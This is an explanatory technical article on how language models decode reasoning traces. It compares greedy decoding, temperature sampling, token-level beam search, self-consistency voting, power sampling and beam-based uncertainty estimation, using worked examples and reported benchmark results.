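# Beam search and variable-level search over language-model reasoning

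## How a language model writes out its reasoning, and what greedy decoding leaves unexplored

Beam search generates text with a language model by extending several unfinished texts at once and discarding the least promising ones along the way. Translation software relied on it for years. Variable-level search is a newer method that does the same with the intermediate results of a model's reasoning, such as a date, a running total or a sub-answer, which researchers call variables. Both methods address a weakness in how a language model ordinarily answers a question that takes several steps. It writes one line of reasoning from start to finish, so a mistake near the start can spoil everything after it.

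### One token at a time

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A separate procedure, the decoding method, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Two decoding methods can therefore get different answers from the same model.

The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule: multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each one taken given everything before it. For a question x and an output of n tokens,

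p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A trace is an output that contains a full line of reasoning, from the question to the answer. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the trace gets longer. A trace of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion, so in practice programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The sum is the trace's log-probability, which is never above zero and is closer to zero for more probable traces.

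*Prompt Sketching for Large Language Models* (Beurer-Kellner, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) starts from the goal of finding the most probable output overall. Nobody can compute this output exactly, because there are too many possibilities. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe the possible outputs as a tree with the question at the root. Each node is a partial text, and its children are that text plus one more token. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the twentieth level of the tree contains about 10⁹⁴ texts.

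Greedy decoding follows a single branch of the tree. At each node it takes the most probable next token, and it never goes back. This takes little compute, because the model runs once per token and tracks only one text. But a slightly less probable token may lead to a much better continuation, and greedy decoding discards that token without exploring what would follow it.

Sampling instead draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each token a raw score u, and sampling at temperature T makes the token's probability proportional to exp(u/T). At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them, and as T approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding. Two tokens with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 move to about 0.58 and 0.42 at a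 temperature of 0.6, and to about 0.88 and 0.12 at 0.1.

Temperature can affect accuracy a good deal. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) tested one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 300 mathematics problems and found that it got 24.1% right at temperature 1 and 39.2% at 0.6. Lowering the temperature all the way to greedy decoding works badly for reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before answering. They often fall into loops or reach the length limit, so greedy decoding is a weak baseline for them. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 for the thinking mode of its Qwen3 models and warns users against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetitions.

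### Writing the steps down

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write intermediate steps before it answers. The few-shot version puts worked examples in the prompt. The zero-shot version adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". The model predicts later text from the steps it has already written, so a hard question becomes a series of easier predictions. In tests by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, OpenAI's now-retired text-davinci-003 solved 8% of a sample of school maths problems when it had to answer immediately and 56% when it wrote out its steps first.

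Those problems came from GSM8K, one of eight benchmarks on which the same researchers tried variable-level search. Five of the eight cover arithmetic, dates and question answering:

- GSM8K consists of school-level word problems with a number as the answer, for instance how much money four girls raised in total when the question gives some of the sums only relative to others.
- Multistep Arithmetic, from the BIG-bench collection of test tasks, asks for the value of a long nested expression over small whole numbers.
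- Date Understanding, also from BIG-bench, describes one date in a sentence or so and asks for another, with lettered options.
- AQuA is a set of algebra word problems with five options each, such as how many identical bouquets can use up 28 white and 98 red tulips (14).
- StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that leave the necessary steps unstated, such as whether a liquid diet rules out some kinds of soup.

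A Date Understanding question shows how these steps can go wrong. If 1 September 2021 was a week ago, what was the date ten days ago? Today is 8 September, so the answer is 29 August. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues print a real model response to this question. When told to choose a letter straight away, the model picked 28 August. When told to reason first, it wrote that ten days ago was eight days before 1 September (it was three), calculated that date as 23 August (it would be 24 August), and then chose option A. Option A was 29 August, so the response counted as correct. Benchmark accuracy measures final answers, so a model can be marked correct on a multiple-choice question despite faulty reasoning.

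### The same question with two dates kept alive

Suppose the model answers the question by filling in two blanks, first today's date and then the date ten days earlier. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Today's date | Probability | Most probable answer after it | Probability | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September (wrong) | 0.55 | 22 August | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| 8 September (right) | 0.45 | 29 August | 0.9 | 0.405 |

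Greedy decoding compares 0.55 with 0.45, writes 1 September, and ends on 22 August with a trace of probability 0.275. It never reaches the option with probability 0.9. The error is in the first blank, since the subtraction in the second is correct: 22 August is ten days before 1 September.

A beam search with room for two hypotheses (partial or complete traces that the search keeps) would keep both dates for one more step. It would then compare whole traces and choose the right one, which has a probability of 0.405 (natural logarithm −0.90), over the wrong one, which has a probability of 0.275 (−1.29). This requires running the model on two texts instead of one. Random sampling at temperature 1 would also produce the right trace, but only 40.5% of the time, and lowering the temperature would make the model more likely to fill the first blank with the wrong date.

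The example assumes that the model becomes less sure after the wrong date. If it gave 22 August a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the wrong trace would score 0.495 and win, and keeping both dates would not help. There is some evidence that the assumption often holds. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, label each segment of the traces that a small reasoning model wrote on competition maths problems. Segments with an error had higher average entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) than valid ones, and entropy spiked where the first error appeared. That result is an average over many traces, and the signal is weaker for any particular trace. When Fan tried to pick out the decisive steps in advance, using token entropy, simple features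 of the text and the model's internal states, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How much lies off the greedy branch

Most of the tree's branches are unimportant. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that the model is close to certain about most tokens in a trace, such as word endings and pieces of formulas, and uncertain about a minority that tend to be connecting words like "however", "since" or "thus". The paper calls these forking tokens because different choices there can send the reasoning in different directions. Placing the fork at one exact token is probably an oversimplification, though. Fan found that swapping in a single token that turned a greedy continuation from wrong to right barely changed the success rate of sampled continuations (by −0.01 to +0.04). Right and wrong traces separated over longer segments. In the date example,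 too, the choice that matters is a whole value rather than a single token.

The branches that greedy decoding skips can contain correct reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave Google's PaLM-2 Large questions with no request for reasoning, forced it to begin with each of its ten most probable first tokens, and decoded greedily from there. One GSM8K question asked for the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. Greedy decoding gave $60, as did several of the alternatives. Starting from the tenth-ranked token, the model worked through the price and reached the correct answer, $64. When asked whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year, the model answered odd under greedy decoding. Starting from either of two lower-ranked tokens, it first wrote down his birth year, 1964, and then correctly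 answered even.

Where the branching happens also matters. On another arithmetic question, where the right answer was 8, a response that opened with the wrong answer 5 was very hard to correct by branching later, whereas Wang and Zhou found that branching midway worked fine in the birth-year task. The next-best branch is also often no better than the best one. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) examined GSM8K questions on which the top-ranked path was wrong and found that the paths ranked just below it were mostly wrong too, with similar wording and intermediate steps. Correct paths became common only further down the ranking. A search that keeps the two or three most probable texts can therefore easily end up with several versions of the same mistake.

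Fan's measurements show roughly how much a single trace misses. On the 300 mathematics problems, one sample from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at temperature 0.6 was right 43.6% of the time, but for 77.3% of the problems at least one of sixteen samples was right. For a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the figures were 73.3% and 92.7%. These gaps are the most that choosing better among the samples could gain, because they assume a correct trace is picked whenever there is one.

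### Whether later text repairs an early mistake

A wrong first date would do little harm if the model reliably corrected it later. Reasoning models do write things like "Wait, I made a mistake", so this is a fair objection to keeping alternatives.

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how the first reasoning step affects the final answer, using questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They cut each trace after its first step, made the model answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one it gave after the full trace. When the early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average, and the drop appeared on both easier and harder questions. Question difficulty could still explain part of the drop, so they also gave the model either a correct solution as its first step or the same solution with the result off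 by 1 or 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished with the right answer 94.8% of the time after the correct solution and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the trace and made the model continue from there. On GSM8K, only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, and the model mostly went on as though the bad step were not there. On BIG-Bench Hard, 40.9% ended in a wrong answer, rising to 64.5% when the corruption changed a number in a multistep arithmetic problem. The written steps seem to affect the answer when the question is hard for the model and hardly at all when it is easy. If so, searching over intermediate results should help most on hard questions.

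Language models can also recover from planted mistakes more often than from their own. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors in the thinking of several reasoning models. The DeepSeek-R1 models still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases with the planted error uncorrected in the text. Without planted errors, wrong thinking was followed by a right answer on at most 1.9% of all GSM8K questions and by a wrong answer on 3.9% to 15.6%. These figures somewhat understate repair because they leave out slips that the model fixed before it finished thinking. A likely reason for the gap is that the model would rarely have written the planted error itself, whereas its own errors, including those made in greedy decoding, are text it gave a high probability.

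The errors a model makes on its own usually start early. Zhu and colleagues found over 85% of first errors in the first 30% of the trace, followed by long stretches of coherent reasoning built on the wrong premise. But later errors can do more harm. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number planted in the last of four steps cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 51.69%, compared with 14.64% for one in the second step, presumably because a late error leaves little text in which to recover. A search that kept alternatives only at the beginning would miss late errors.

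Zhu and colleagues also sampled new continuations from the last valid segment of each failed trace. For more than 20% of the failures, at least one continuation reached the correct answer, so the model could have solved those problems from that point. For the rest, none did, and a search that had kept only that prefix would have failed as well.

The model seems to fail to go back on its own mostly because it doesn't notice its mistakes. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) covers 15,200 traces from four open models, which had to state their confidence as a percentage while they reasoned. The models mostly failed to flag their errors as they wrote them. When the researchers inserted an expression of uncertainty, the models turned away from wrong paths more often, but even with the error pointed out, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. None of the models in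 these repair experiments has more than about 32 billion parameters, so the largest current systems may well catch more of their own mistakes.

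## Choosing what the search should maximise

A search that keeps several hypotheses needs a score to choose between them. In the date example, the score was the probability of the whole trace, and the highest-scoring trace gave the right date. A search could also look for the most probable answer, adding up the probabilities of all the traces that lead to it, or for the trace that is most likely to be correct. On some questions, these three targets give three different answers.

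### Three targets

Split a trace y into its reasoning r and its final answer a. Beam search in its usual form looks for the most probable trace (argmax means the choice that makes the expression largest):

(r*, a*) = argmax over r and a of p(r, a | x)

The person asking usually doesn't care which trace the answer came from. A maths problem has many valid solutions that differ in wording or in the order of the steps, and each one carries a small part of the answer's probability. The most probable answer adds all those parts up:

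a* = argmax over a of p(a | x), where p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r, a | x)

The trace most likely to be correct depends on a different quantity altogether:

y* = argmax over y of P(y is correct | x)

The model's token probabilities do not provide this last number, because a model can give a high probability to a common mistake. It has to come from another source, such as the model's assessment of its own answer or a process reward model, which is trained to estimate whether each step of a trace is correct. "Correct" also needs a definition. The printed response to the Date Understanding question reached the right option through faulty steps, so it is correct only if the steps don't count.

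The numbers below are invented. The remaining 0.15 of the probability belongs to many rarer traces, each with a different answer.

| Trace | Probability | Answer | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | X | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | Y | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.18 | Y | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.12 | Y | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.05 | Z | 0.7 |

The most probable trace gives X. The most probable answer is Y, because the traces that give Y have a total probability of 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.50, against 0.30 for X. The trace most likely to be correct gives Z, but the model hardly ever writes that trace.

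Decision theory gives a reason to prefer the summed probability to the single trace. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats decoding as a decision with a loss function, which sets the penalty for each possible mistake. Choosing the most probable text is the best decision only if every output that differs from the target text gets the same penalty, however small the difference. The paper concludes that maximising probability is the wrong objective rather than an imperfect one, and points to minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the output with the lowest expected loss. If the loss depends only on whether the final answer is right, the answer with the highest summed probability has the lowest expected loss.

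The most probable trace still has a practical advantage, because a program can compute the exact probability of any trace it has but cannot add up the probabilities of all the traces that reach an answer. When one trace accounts for most of an answer's probability, as in the date example, the two targets lead to the same answer.

### Search error and model error

A search can go wrong in two ways. A search error occurs when the search misses a hypothesis that scores higher than the one it returned. A model error occurs when the score ranks a wrong hypothesis above the right one, so a better search does not help.

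The date example shows both. Greedy decoding missed the more probable trace, which was a search error, and keeping two hypotheses fixed it. In the variant where the continuation is as probable after the wrong first date as after the right one, the wrong trace is the most probable. Greedy decoding already returns that trace, so there is no search error to fix. A beam of two or two thousand hypotheses also ends on 22 August, and only a different score can change the answer.

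Widening the search can lower accuracy. If the most probable trace is wrong, a narrow search may miss it and return a correct one instead.

Anyone with a correct trace for a question can tell a search error from a model error by having the model score that trace, token by token, and comparing the total with the score of the trace the search returned. A higher total for the correct trace proves a search error. A lower total suggests a model error, although another wording of the correct solution might have scored higher than the returned trace.

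*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) tested language models on logical proofs. The researchers sampled 40 traces per question, grouped those that made the same logical steps, and added up a length-adjusted probability for each group. On 100 five-step questions about fictional categories, 56% of the resulting proofs were valid, compared with 54.5% without the sampling, which is not a significant difference. On the failed questions they inspected, the model gave the wrong proof a higher overall probability than the right one, so they concluded that beam search would not help with planning a proof.

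Whether a wrong answer counts as a model error depends on the score. If Y is the right answer in the table above, scoring by the probability of the single trace gives a model error, but scoring by the summed probability does not. If Z is right, both scores give a model error.

### Voting as an estimate of the most probable answer

Self-consistency estimates the summed probability by sampling. The method, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, draws m traces independently and returns the most common final answer.

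a* = argmax over a of the number of samples i with aᵢ = a

Sampling draws each trace in proportion to its probability, so the share of samples that end in a given answer estimates p(a | x). No individual trace has to be probable. In the table above, a single sample gives Y only half the time. With ten samples, Y gets more votes than X about 71% of the time, and with forty, about 91%. Wang and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, so they estimated the most probable answer under a slightly sharpened version of each model.

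Voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4% on GSM8K, from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA. Wang and colleagues also compared voting with beam search, using a much weaker model, UL2-20B, on AQuA and on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent with one, five or ten traces.

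| Test | Method | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Beam search, best trace | 23.6 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| AQuA | Vote over the beam's traces | 23.6 | 19.8 | 21.2 |
| AQuA | Vote over sampled traces | 19.7 | 24.9 | 25.3 |
| MultiArith | Beam search, best trace | 10.7 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| MultiArith | Vote over the beam's traces | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| MultiArith | Vote over sampled traces | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

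At ten traces, voting over samples beats beam search on both tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since the traces in a beam tend to resemble each other. On AQuA, beam search got worse as the beam widened, which is what model error would produce, but this is weak evidence because guessing scores 20% and every AQuA figure in the table is within about six points of that. On MultiArith, beam search was slightly ahead at five traces.

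Another of their experiments isolates the choice of target better. They took the same number of samples from code-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, but returned the answer of the sample with the highest log-probability instead of the most common answer. This improved accuracy by much less than the vote did, and because the number of samples was the same, the difference comes from what each method maximised.

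#### A single sample is no better than greedy decoding

On ordinary models, random sampling does not produce better traces than greedy decoding, so this does not explain why voting helps. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on the questions with numerical answers in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It replaced greedy decoding with one sample per question at temperature 0.7 and measured the gain from chain-of-thought, meaning accuracy with written steps minus accuracy when the model answers directly. Sampling changed this gain by −0.2 points when the model was only asked for a direct answer and by −0.7 points when it was forced to give one, and both 95% intervals include zero. A shift that moved both accuracies equally would not show up in this comparison.

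*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) compared greedy decoding with a single sample at temperature 0.8 on 200 GSM8K problems, using five checkpoints of a model in training. Greedy decoding averaged 64.6% accuracy and the single sample averaged 61.5%. Since one sampled trace is no more accurate than the greedy one, the gain from self-consistency must come from comparing several traces.

Small reasoning models are an exception because they tend to loop. The one Fan tested got 73.3% right with a single sample but only 61.7% with greedy decoding. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found gaps of 12 to 18 points for a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, but at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math. For models that loop, a vote may beat greedy decoding only because sampling avoids the loops, so a single sample is the fairer baseline.

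#### Diminishing returns

In the 2022 experiments, accuracy was still rising slowly at 40 traces, but Wang and colleagues advised starting with five or ten, which gave most of the gain. Voting over a few traces still helps newer models. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) drew eight traces per question from three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Voting beat a single sample by 5.4 to 12.7 points on LiveAoPSBench, a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and by 3.5 to 7.2 points on university physics problems. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained least on both. In 2022, by contrast, larger models gained more than the small UL2, probably because UL2 solved so few problems that its correct answers seldom won a vote.

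Returns diminish because extra samples only reduce the noise in the vote, and that noise shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. With more samples, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. If that answer is wrong, as Y is in the table when Z is right, more samples make the vote more likely to return it.

### Sharpening the distribution over whole traces

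The best case for whole-trace probability as a target comes from a method called power sampling, by Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Instead of looking for the single most probable trace, power sampling draws traces at random from a sharpened distribution:

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α, with α > 1 and the sum running over all traces y′

At α = 1 this is the model's own distribution. As α grows, probability concentrates on the most probable trace, so α interpolates between ordinary sampling and always choosing that trace.

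Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it sharpens each token choice separately, without regard to what follows. In the date example, suppose that after 1 September, 22 August has probability 0.5 and ten other dates share the rest equally, while after 8 September the remaining 0.1 goes to one other date. The model writes 8 September 45% of the time, but only 31% of the time at temperature 0.25. Power sampling with α = 4 raises the figure to 82%, because the correct first date has one very probable continuation, while the wrong one's probability is spread over many.

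Nobody can compute the sum in the denominator, so Karan and Du used Metropolis–Hastings, a standard algorithm that needs only the ratio between two traces. Their version writes a trace in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after that position, and accepts the new version y′ in place of the old version y with probability

min{1, [p(y′)^α × q(y | y′)] / [p(y)^α × q(y′ | y)]}

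where q(y′ | y) is the chance that a rewrite of y produces y′. It repeats this ten times per block. The rewriting makes the method generate about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500.

On that benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at temperature 0.25 and 74.8% with power sampling. After reinforcement learning, the same model scored 78.5% without search. Most of power sampling's improvement over ordinary sampling therefore came from lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation. Across the three models that Karan and Du tested, power sampling scored 3.0 to 7.8 points higher than low-temperature sampling. They got the best results at α = 4 rather than at larger values, and note that maximising probability outright is not necessarily best for reasoning.

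Later work tried to reduce the method's computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) rewrites mainly at positions where the model is uncertain about the next token. *Power-SMC* (2026) is close to a beam search with random selection. It generates many traces in parallel, gives each a weight that reflects its sharpened probability, and occasionally duplicates traces with high weights and drops those with low ones.

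Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these methods do not actually sample from the sharpened distribution. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 traces, the weight collapsed onto about eight of them within 64 tokens, and the final traces had only six distinct beginnings. To find out what was producing the gains, they tried a much simpler procedure that writes 16 traces at temperature 0.25, stops every 64 tokens, keeps the four with the highest log-probability, and copies those to get back to 16. This is essentially a beam search with steps of 64 tokens. They ran it on MATH-500 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

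| Test | Model | Temperature 0.25 | Power-SMC | Keep the best four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 63.1% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.4% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| MATH-500 | Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct | 41.7% | 46.6% | 45.6% |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 31.4% | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.1% | 35.8% | 32.6% |
| GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct | 29.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% |

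On maths, the simple search recovers nearly all of the gain, which supports their view that the gain comes from selecting probable traces. On GPQA, it does worse than a single low-temperature sample for all three models. Whole-trace probability seems to be a useful score for competition maths but a poor one for hard science questions, at least in models of this size.

Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly, which avoids the sampling problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best results of any method they tried on that model. The same training made Qwen2.5-7B-Base write uselessly short answers, because a shorter trace has fewer probabilities to multiply and so tends to score higher. The approximate samplers avoided this failure only because they never got close enough to their target for the score's bias toward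 short traces to matter.

The advantage can disappear on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling with α = 4 on AIME problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base. Power sampling solved 13.75% of the 2025 problems and 10.00% of the problems from 2022 to 2024, while greedy decoding solved 13.33% and 11.11%. Power sampling also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

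Sharpening is riskier still when combined with a vote. In the invented table, squaring the probabilities (α = 2) gives X a weight of 0.30² = 0.0900 and Y a weight of 0.20² + 0.18² + 0.12² = 0.0868, so X overtakes Y. At α = 4, X has nearly three times the weight of Y. In the 2022 self-consistency paper, Wang and colleagues got 59.9% accuracy on GSM8K when they weighted each vote by the raw probability of its trace, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. Sharpening probably explains the gap. Probable traces already turn up more often among the samples, so weighting them by probability counts that probability twice, which amounts to sharpening with α = 2.

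Yang and colleagues saw the same thing with 2026 models. They weighted the votes of their eight traces as power sampling with α = 4 would. This sharpening lowered accuracy below that of a plain vote in all six combinations of model and benchmark in maths and physics. The worst case was Nemotron-4B on LiveAoPSBench, which dropped from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% of a single sample. In one setting they examined, sharpening raised the average probability of a correct trace from 0.433 to 0.464, but the strongest wrong answer gained more, so the correct answer went from leading by 0.132 on average to trailing by 0.072. On a programming benchmark, sharpening beat the plain vote for two models out of three. They then tried a gentler weighting that uses only the rank of each trace's probability and caps the bonus for the top ranks. Over all nine settings, its accuracy ranged from 1.0 point below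 the plain vote to 1.5 points above it.

### Measuring confidence with the leftover hypotheses

A beam search normally returns its best hypothesis and discards the rest. The discarded hypotheses contain information about the model's confidence, because when the model is confident of an answer, the beam fills with variants of it.

Self-consistency gives a similar signal. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the majority correlates strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. But sampling is wasteful when answers are short because the same text often recurs, whereas the hypotheses in a beam are always distinct. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (ICLR 2026) that 30% to 50% of samples were repeats when the answer was two to four tokens long.

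Their method runs a beam search of width M and gives each hypothesis bᵢ a weight equal to its share of the beam's total probability:

wᵢ = p(bᵢ | x) / Σⱼ p(bⱼ | x)

The uncertainty of an answer y* is then the weighted average of how much the hypotheses differ from it:

U(y*) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (1 − s(bᵢ, y*))

Here s is a similarity between 0 and 1, given by a separate model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Suppose a beam contains "8 September" with probability 0.5, "September 8th" with 0.2 and "1 September" with 0.1. The weights are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. If the similarity model treats the first two as the same answer and the third as a different one, the uncertainty of "8 September" is 0.125.

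The beam estimate is biased because it ignores every answer outside the beam, while an average over random samples is unbiased but noisy. Fadeeva and colleagues proved that the beam estimate has the lower expected squared error whenever the beam holds more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the total probability, or about 84% for M = 10 hypotheses. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions they checked from TriviaQA met this condition. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the beam estimate can still be more accurate than sampling when the condition is not met.

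They tested it on six question-answering datasets with base and instruction-tuned versions of three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how well the uncertainty scores identify answers to reject, where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is perfect. With the formula above, the result rose from 0.505 with ten samples to 0.543 with ten beam hypotheses for Llama 3.1 8B base, and from 0.206 to 0.252 for Gemma 3 4B instruct. Across five uncertainty formulas and six models, the beam version was ahead in 29 of the thirty comparisons and level in the other. Many of the differences are smaller than the margin of error on each figure, but luck is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. Three to five hypotheses were enough for most of the benefit. Asking the model whether its own answer was true did far worse, scoring between −0.114 and 0.110.

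The advantage over sampling shrinks as answers get longer and is negligible from about seven tokens. The tested answers were at most 20 tokens long, while a reasoning trace can run to hundreds. The method is better suited to short text, which would include an intermediate date or a running total, although Fadeeva and colleagues tested only final answers.

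## Searching token by token

Token-level beam search is the usual way to look for a trace more probable than the greedy one. Common language-model software, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, includes it. After every token, the search chooses which unfinished hypotheses to keep, and most of its successes and failures on reasoning come from how it chooses.

### The algorithm

The beam width K is the number of hypotheses the search keeps after each selection. In the basic version, the score S of a hypothesis is its log-probability so far.

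1. Start with the question alone as the only hypothesis, with a score of 0.
2. Run the model on each unfinished hypothesis to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. Extend each hypothesis with each of its K most probable next tokens, and add the logarithm of the new token's probability to the score.
4. Of the resulting K × K candidates, keep the K with the highest scores and drop the rest.
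5. Set aside any hypothesis that has just produced the end marker, a special token that closes the text. Return to step 2 until the stopping rule applies, then output the best finished hypothesis.

Step 3 in symbols is

S(y₁ … yₜ) = S(y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

*A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016) describes standard beam search as extending each of K hypotheses with its K most likely next tokens, then keeping the K highest-scoring candidates overall. Considering only K tokens per hypothesis doesn't change the result, because any other token would score below K candidates from the same hypothesis. With K = 1, this is greedy decoding.

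The answer to "What is 3 + 4 × 2?" is 11, but a model that works from left to right gets 14. Wang and Zhou saw PaLM-2 Large make this mistake on multistep arithmetic. The example below uses invented probabilities and a beam width of 2, and it counts each short piece of text as one token.

| Step | Candidate | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.45 | kept |
| 1 | 8 + | 0.35 | kept |
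| 2 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315 | kept |
| 2 | 14, end | 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 | kept, finished |
| 2 | 14 because | 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 | dropped |
| 2 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035 | dropped |
| 3 | 8 + 3 = 11, end | 0.315 × 0.8 = 0.252 | finished |

Greedy decoding writes "14" and stops, with a probability of 0.225. Beam search finds the right answer, with a probability of 0.252. It never extends the remaining first token, "7 ×", which has a probability of 0.20. This does no harm here, because no trace that starts with "7 ×" can have a probability above 0.20. But a dropped hypothesis can be the start of the most probable trace, so beam search can make search errors.

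In step 2, the search compares texts with the same number of tokens, however far their reasoning has got, so a finished answer competes with an unfinished calculation. BeamVar, a version of beam search for templates, compares only hypotheses that are filling the same blank.

### Short outputs, length normalisation and stopping rules

Log-probability favours short texts, so the length of a solution can decide the outcome of a search. Suppose the model uses two more tokens, each with probability 0.9, to write out the same correct reasoning. The solution's probability falls to 0.252 × 0.81 = 0.204, which is less than the 0.225 of the solution that gives 14, so the beam search returns 14.

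Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens n:

score(y) = (1/n) × log p(y | x)

*Single-Queue Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) traces the first clear description of it to work by Graves in 2012. In the example, the wrong answer has two tokens and a log-probability of −1.49, averaging −0.75 per token. The correct solution has five tokens and a log-probability of −1.59, averaging −0.32 per token, so it ranks higher. A weaker version divides the log-probability by the token count raised to a power between 0 and 1.

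Predictable words raise a trace's average log-probability whether or not they help with the problem, so a trace full of padding or repetition can score well. Normalising by length also helps only where the better traces are longer. Wang and Zhou had PaLM-2 Large write ten traces for each of 100 GSM8K questions, each starting from a different first token, and picked one by its score. Picking by plain log-probability got 37% right, worse than greedy decoding at 44%, while picking by length-normalised log-probability got 51%. On questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year, where a good trace can be very short, plain log-probability got 55%, and greedy decoding and length-normalised log-probability both got 57%.

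The stopping rule also affects the length of the output that the search selects. In the version that *Noisy Parallel Approximate Decoding for Conditional Recurrent Language Model* (2016) describes, each finished hypothesis uses up one of the K places in the beam, and the search ends when no places are left. According to *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022), widely used software, including Transformers, uses a first come, first served rule instead. It keeps the beam full of unfinished hypotheses, stops when K hypotheses have finished, and discards the unfinished ones, which can include a longer trace that would have scored better. The 2022 paper proposes a one-line change that lets the user set how many finished candidates to wait for.

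With plain log-probabilities, the search can safely stop as soon as a finished hypothesis scores higher than every unfinished one, because adding tokens never raises a score. Length normalisation removes this guarantee, because an average can rise. In the example, the unfinished "8 + 3 = 11" has an average of −0.58, and adding the end marker raises it to −0.46. To stop early, a program then needs a limit on how much a longer text could still gain. *Best-First Beam Search* (2020) describes a 2017 translation method that caps the reward for length, using a fixed guess at the ratio of output length to input length.

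### Why very wide beams made translations worse

Neural translation systems of the 2010s relied on small beams. Widening the beam beyond a modest width made translations worse, although researchers had expected the opposite because a wider beam usually finds a more probable output. These were model errors rather than search errors, because the model assigned higher probabilities to worse translations.

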